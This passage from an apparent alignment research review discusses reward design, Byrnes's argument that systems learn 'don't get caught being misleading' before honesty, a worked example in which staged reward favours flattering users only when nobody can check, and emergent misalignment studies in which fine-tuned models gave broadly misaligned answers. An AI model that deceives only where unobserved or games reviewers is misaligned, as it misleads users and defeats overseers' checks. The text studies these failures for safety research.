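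The compression account of Marty and colleagues suggests how noise could keep a network following the true aim for longer. Suppose the true aim and the rating process disagree on 2% of yes-or-no labels, and a rule describing the rating process takes 1,000 bits more than a rule that points to the aim. With clean labels, following the aim takes about 0.14 extra bits per example, so the longer rule gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 examples. If chance flips 30% of the labels, the difference falls to about 0.01 bits per example, and the switch comes only after about 105,000 examples. Noise therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. The delay also depends on the rating process being hard to describe. A network trained on a lot of text about how companies train AI may already have a concept of that process, and could point to it in just as few bits as the aim.

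Wentworth relies on noise, not on the order of learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes restates the idea as an argument about time, by analogy with overfitting:

1. The intended aim is simple by the learner's own standard.
2. Early updates therefore capture it.
3. Later updates fit the flaws in the reward.
4. Stopping in time, or softening training with methods such as dropout and weight decay, keeps the aim and leaves out the flaws.

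### Honesty and not getting caught

Byrnes doubts that the intended behaviour is learned first. He sees no reason to think that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn the second rule first, because it is directly connected to the person's annoyance, which the system can observe immediately. Early stopping would then preserve the wrong aim, since the system would have learned "a bad model right from the very first gradient update".

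Further training would not help either. Suppose a system gives 50 misleading answers and users notice and object to 30 of them. The rule "don't be misleading" wrongly predicts a penalty for the other 20, while "don't get caught" predicts every penalty correctly. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues more generally that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. This is worse than two motives leading to equal reward, because here the unintended motive leads to more.

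Byrnes is confident about the order but offers no experiment. His reason also depends on who gives the feedback. If reviewers later penalise lies that users missed, the user's annoyance is no longer the best predictor of the reward. The system could still learn to avoid being caught by the reviewers, but it would have to predict what they can check, which may be harder than predicting annoyance.

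In the comments on the essay, one reader argues that a very capable system would mislead people for a different reason, because doing so without getting caught helps it achieve other goals. Byrnes replies that both reasons are possible, just as a runner may avoid stubbing a toe because an injury would spoil a race or just because it hurts. The reader also doubts that learning "don't be misleading" would be enough, because a system might find plans that mislead people without triggering its aversion to misleading them. In the same way, someone who dislikes a smelly passage on the way to work will happily wear a mask that blocks the smell.

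Another reader defends the optimistic view by pointing out that language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions that come partly from human culture. Byrnes agrees that present language models are basically fine and attributes this to their imitation of human data, but he expects reinforcement learning to have more influence on later systems. On this view, Wentworth's argument is strongest when training consists mostly of prediction, with only a little reinforcement learning.

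### Too much and too little sculpting

Byrnes connects over-sculpting with specification gaming, in which a system exploits errors in its reward. He connects under-sculpting with goal misgeneralisation, in which aims that worked in training go wrong in new situations. With over-sculpting, one can at least study the reward function and ask which strategies would score well. The result of under-sculpting is harder to predict, because it depends on the order of learning and perhaps even on the random seed.

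Byrnes considers this path dependence a minor danger compared with what he calls concept extrapolation. Designers want AI systems to pursue broad aims such as helpfulness or human flourishing, but he argues that these aims extend to new situations less naturally than they seem to. People judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions. An AI system without such reactions has only its learned associations, which may conflict and leave its behaviour in new situations unsettled.

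One reader objects that the two terms suggest a safe middle point between them, when a system can have both problems at once. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates at a chosen time would work, and looks for ways to block only some of them. He takes human compassion as his model, which he thinks people learn from others who are physically present and mostly do not unlearn when those others are absent. A staged reward is less selective, because moving to a new stage changes what the system learns in every situation at once.

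A capable system might also block updates itself by avoiding situations in which a second reward would change its aims. The second reward then couldn't refine those aims. Byrnes compares this to his own choice never to try cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Another reader suggests treating the reward function as the start of an "alignment curriculum", much like bringing up a child. Byrnes replies that the training environment matters, but no environment can make up for a bad reward function.

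### Approval first, then a penalty for flattery

Suppose a designer first rewards a chatbot for user approval and later adds a penalty for flattery. The designer sees approval as a broad signal, but it partly rewards agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that matching the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answers people prefer. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a network trained to predict the raters' preferences, which can add its own errors. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on hard tests that control for style.

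In an invented example of 100 conversations, each user states a belief, and 80 of the users are right. Of the 20 who are wrong, 15 approve only if the assistant agrees with them and 5 approve only if it corrects them. The later reward comes from reviewers, who can verify the facts in 10 of those 15 cases and reward the true answer there.

| Rule | Reward for approval | Reward with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
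| Always agree | 95 | 85 |
| Always tell the truth | 85 | 95 |
| Agree only when it pays | 100 | 100 |

The second reward ranks honesty above constant agreement, as the designer hoped. But it gives the highest score to careful flattery, in which the chatbot flatters users only when nobody can check. Careful flattery is also closer to the constant agreement learned in the first stage. Moving to it changes 15 answers and gains 15 points, while moving to honesty changes 20 answers and gains 10. The second reward would therefore refine what the first one built, as the sculpting picture requires, but the result could be careful flattery rather than honesty.

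Whether the chatbot learns agreement or honesty first depends partly on which is simpler, and the measures of simplicity disagree.

| Measure | Simpler rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, as the question changes | Agree | The answer depends only on the user's opinion |
| Frequency, as the opinion changes | Tell the truth | The answer stays the same |
| Description length, from scratch | Agree | Telling the truth requires many facts |
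| Description length, after learning from text | Probably tell the truth | The model knows the facts, and need not infer what each user believes |
| Order of data statistics | Agree | Approval depends on a match between two things, the opinion and the answer |

Opening every answer with a compliment is simpler than either rule by all of these measures, because the compliment can be the same in every conversation. A network might therefore learn it first. It is also the easiest kind of flattery for reviewers to notice, so if it disappeared in the second stage, that would be weak evidence that the chatbot had stopped agreeing with false beliefs.

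Description length could help the designer in the second stage. "Tell the truth" is shorter than "tell the truth unless nobody can check", so a network corrected in 15 cases might also be honest in the other 5, even though honesty loses reward there. As with Wentworth's window, enough data would remove this advantage.

### When the broader solution is easier

Researchers have compared a broad solution with a narrow one in studies of emergent misalignment, where training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, the trained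 model said that AI should enslave humans.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise, to find out why models don't learn just the narrow task. Ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Mixing in enough good advice on other subjects to remove the general misalignment also reduced bad medical advice to less than 5% of the time. They succeeded only by penalising changes in the model's answers outside medicine. This model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

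They then compared the solutions in three ways. Each consisted of a small set of trained numbers added to one layer of the model.

- For efficiency, they rescaled these numbers to different overall sizes and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller size.
- For stability, they replaced the numbers x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x and ε sets its strength. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.
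- They also removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training. It turned into the general solution.

Here, a solution is simple if it needs only a small change to the weights and tolerates noise. This differs from simplicity as low frequency, short description or low-order statistics. In the comments, a contributor suggests that the narrow solution is harder because the model must decide whether each question is medical, and rare mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the training set a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives 95% of the bad answers a probability of 95%, but mistakes the remaining questions for non-medical ones and gives their bad answers a probability of 1%. Its average probability is slightly higher, but its loss is 0.28. Another commenter doubts that a model would often make this mistake.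 A third relates the result to the order of statistics, because a general change of character applies to every question, while a narrow one requires the model to learn how the answer should depend on the question.

This result could help a designer if good character is as easy to learn as bad character, because broadly rewarding honest behaviour might then make a model honest well beyond the training situations. But the general solution is not always the intended one. A developer who wanted a model to give bad advice only about medicine, perhaps to test medical students, would have intended the narrow solution, whereas training produced the general one.

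Later work also found that the narrow solution is hard to reach, at least by simple means. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked emergent misalignment by constraining a model's internal features, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued beyond one epoch.

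However, there may be more than one general solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave less harmful answers to questions further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical advice and on financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

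These findings fit the third premise badly, because how far a behaviour spreads depends on features such as format that a designer might consider irrelevant. In another example, from *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. When answer lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

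### Whether the easier solution comes first

Soligo and colleagues' comparisons do not measure which solution a model learns first under ordinary training. A solution can be efficient and stable once found but still take a long time to find, as in grokking. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied the order of learning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by testing checkpoints of models trained on insecure code and on reckless medical advice. They looked for the last checkpoint before a statistically significant decline in the models' general behaviour.

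| | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs or models that became broadly misaligned | 28% of runs | All 12 models |
| Average share of the task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% | 38.6% |
| Cases avoidable while keeping at least 90% of the task | 71% | None |

With code, early stopping worked much as the optimistic argument implies, but the models learned the narrow skill first and the broad change of character later, the reverse of a sculptor's coarse-to-fine order. With medical advice, the broad change came much earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to how closely the training data resemble the test questions, since bad medical advice is already about harming people. The observed order may partly reflect the test's sensitivity, because a small early change in character could have gone undetected.

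Betley and colleagues saw a similar order but drew a different conclusion. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on either insecure or secure code, the two versions began to write different code before step 40 and to differ in general behaviour after it. Coding skill kept improving after that, so they doubted that early stopping was a good remedy. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the task remains to be learned when misalignment appears, which may vary between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from code in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters trained on other narrow datasets.

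Bad traits can also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* tracks a 7-billion-parameter model and finds that, in medical training, made-up facts increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. In mathematics training, made-up facts increased but malicious behaviour did not follow. A checkpoint that passes a test for one bad trait may therefore already have another.

All of these experiments trained models on fixed examples. If a model learned from reward instead, the order in which it learned behaviours would also depend on which ones it already tended to produce. An experimenter could test Byrnes's prediction by saving checkpoints while a chatbot learned from approval, then asking each checkpoint about subjects the user was mistaken about. The test would be most informative when the chatbot had reason to think that nobody could check its answer, though the experimenter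 would need to know the truth.
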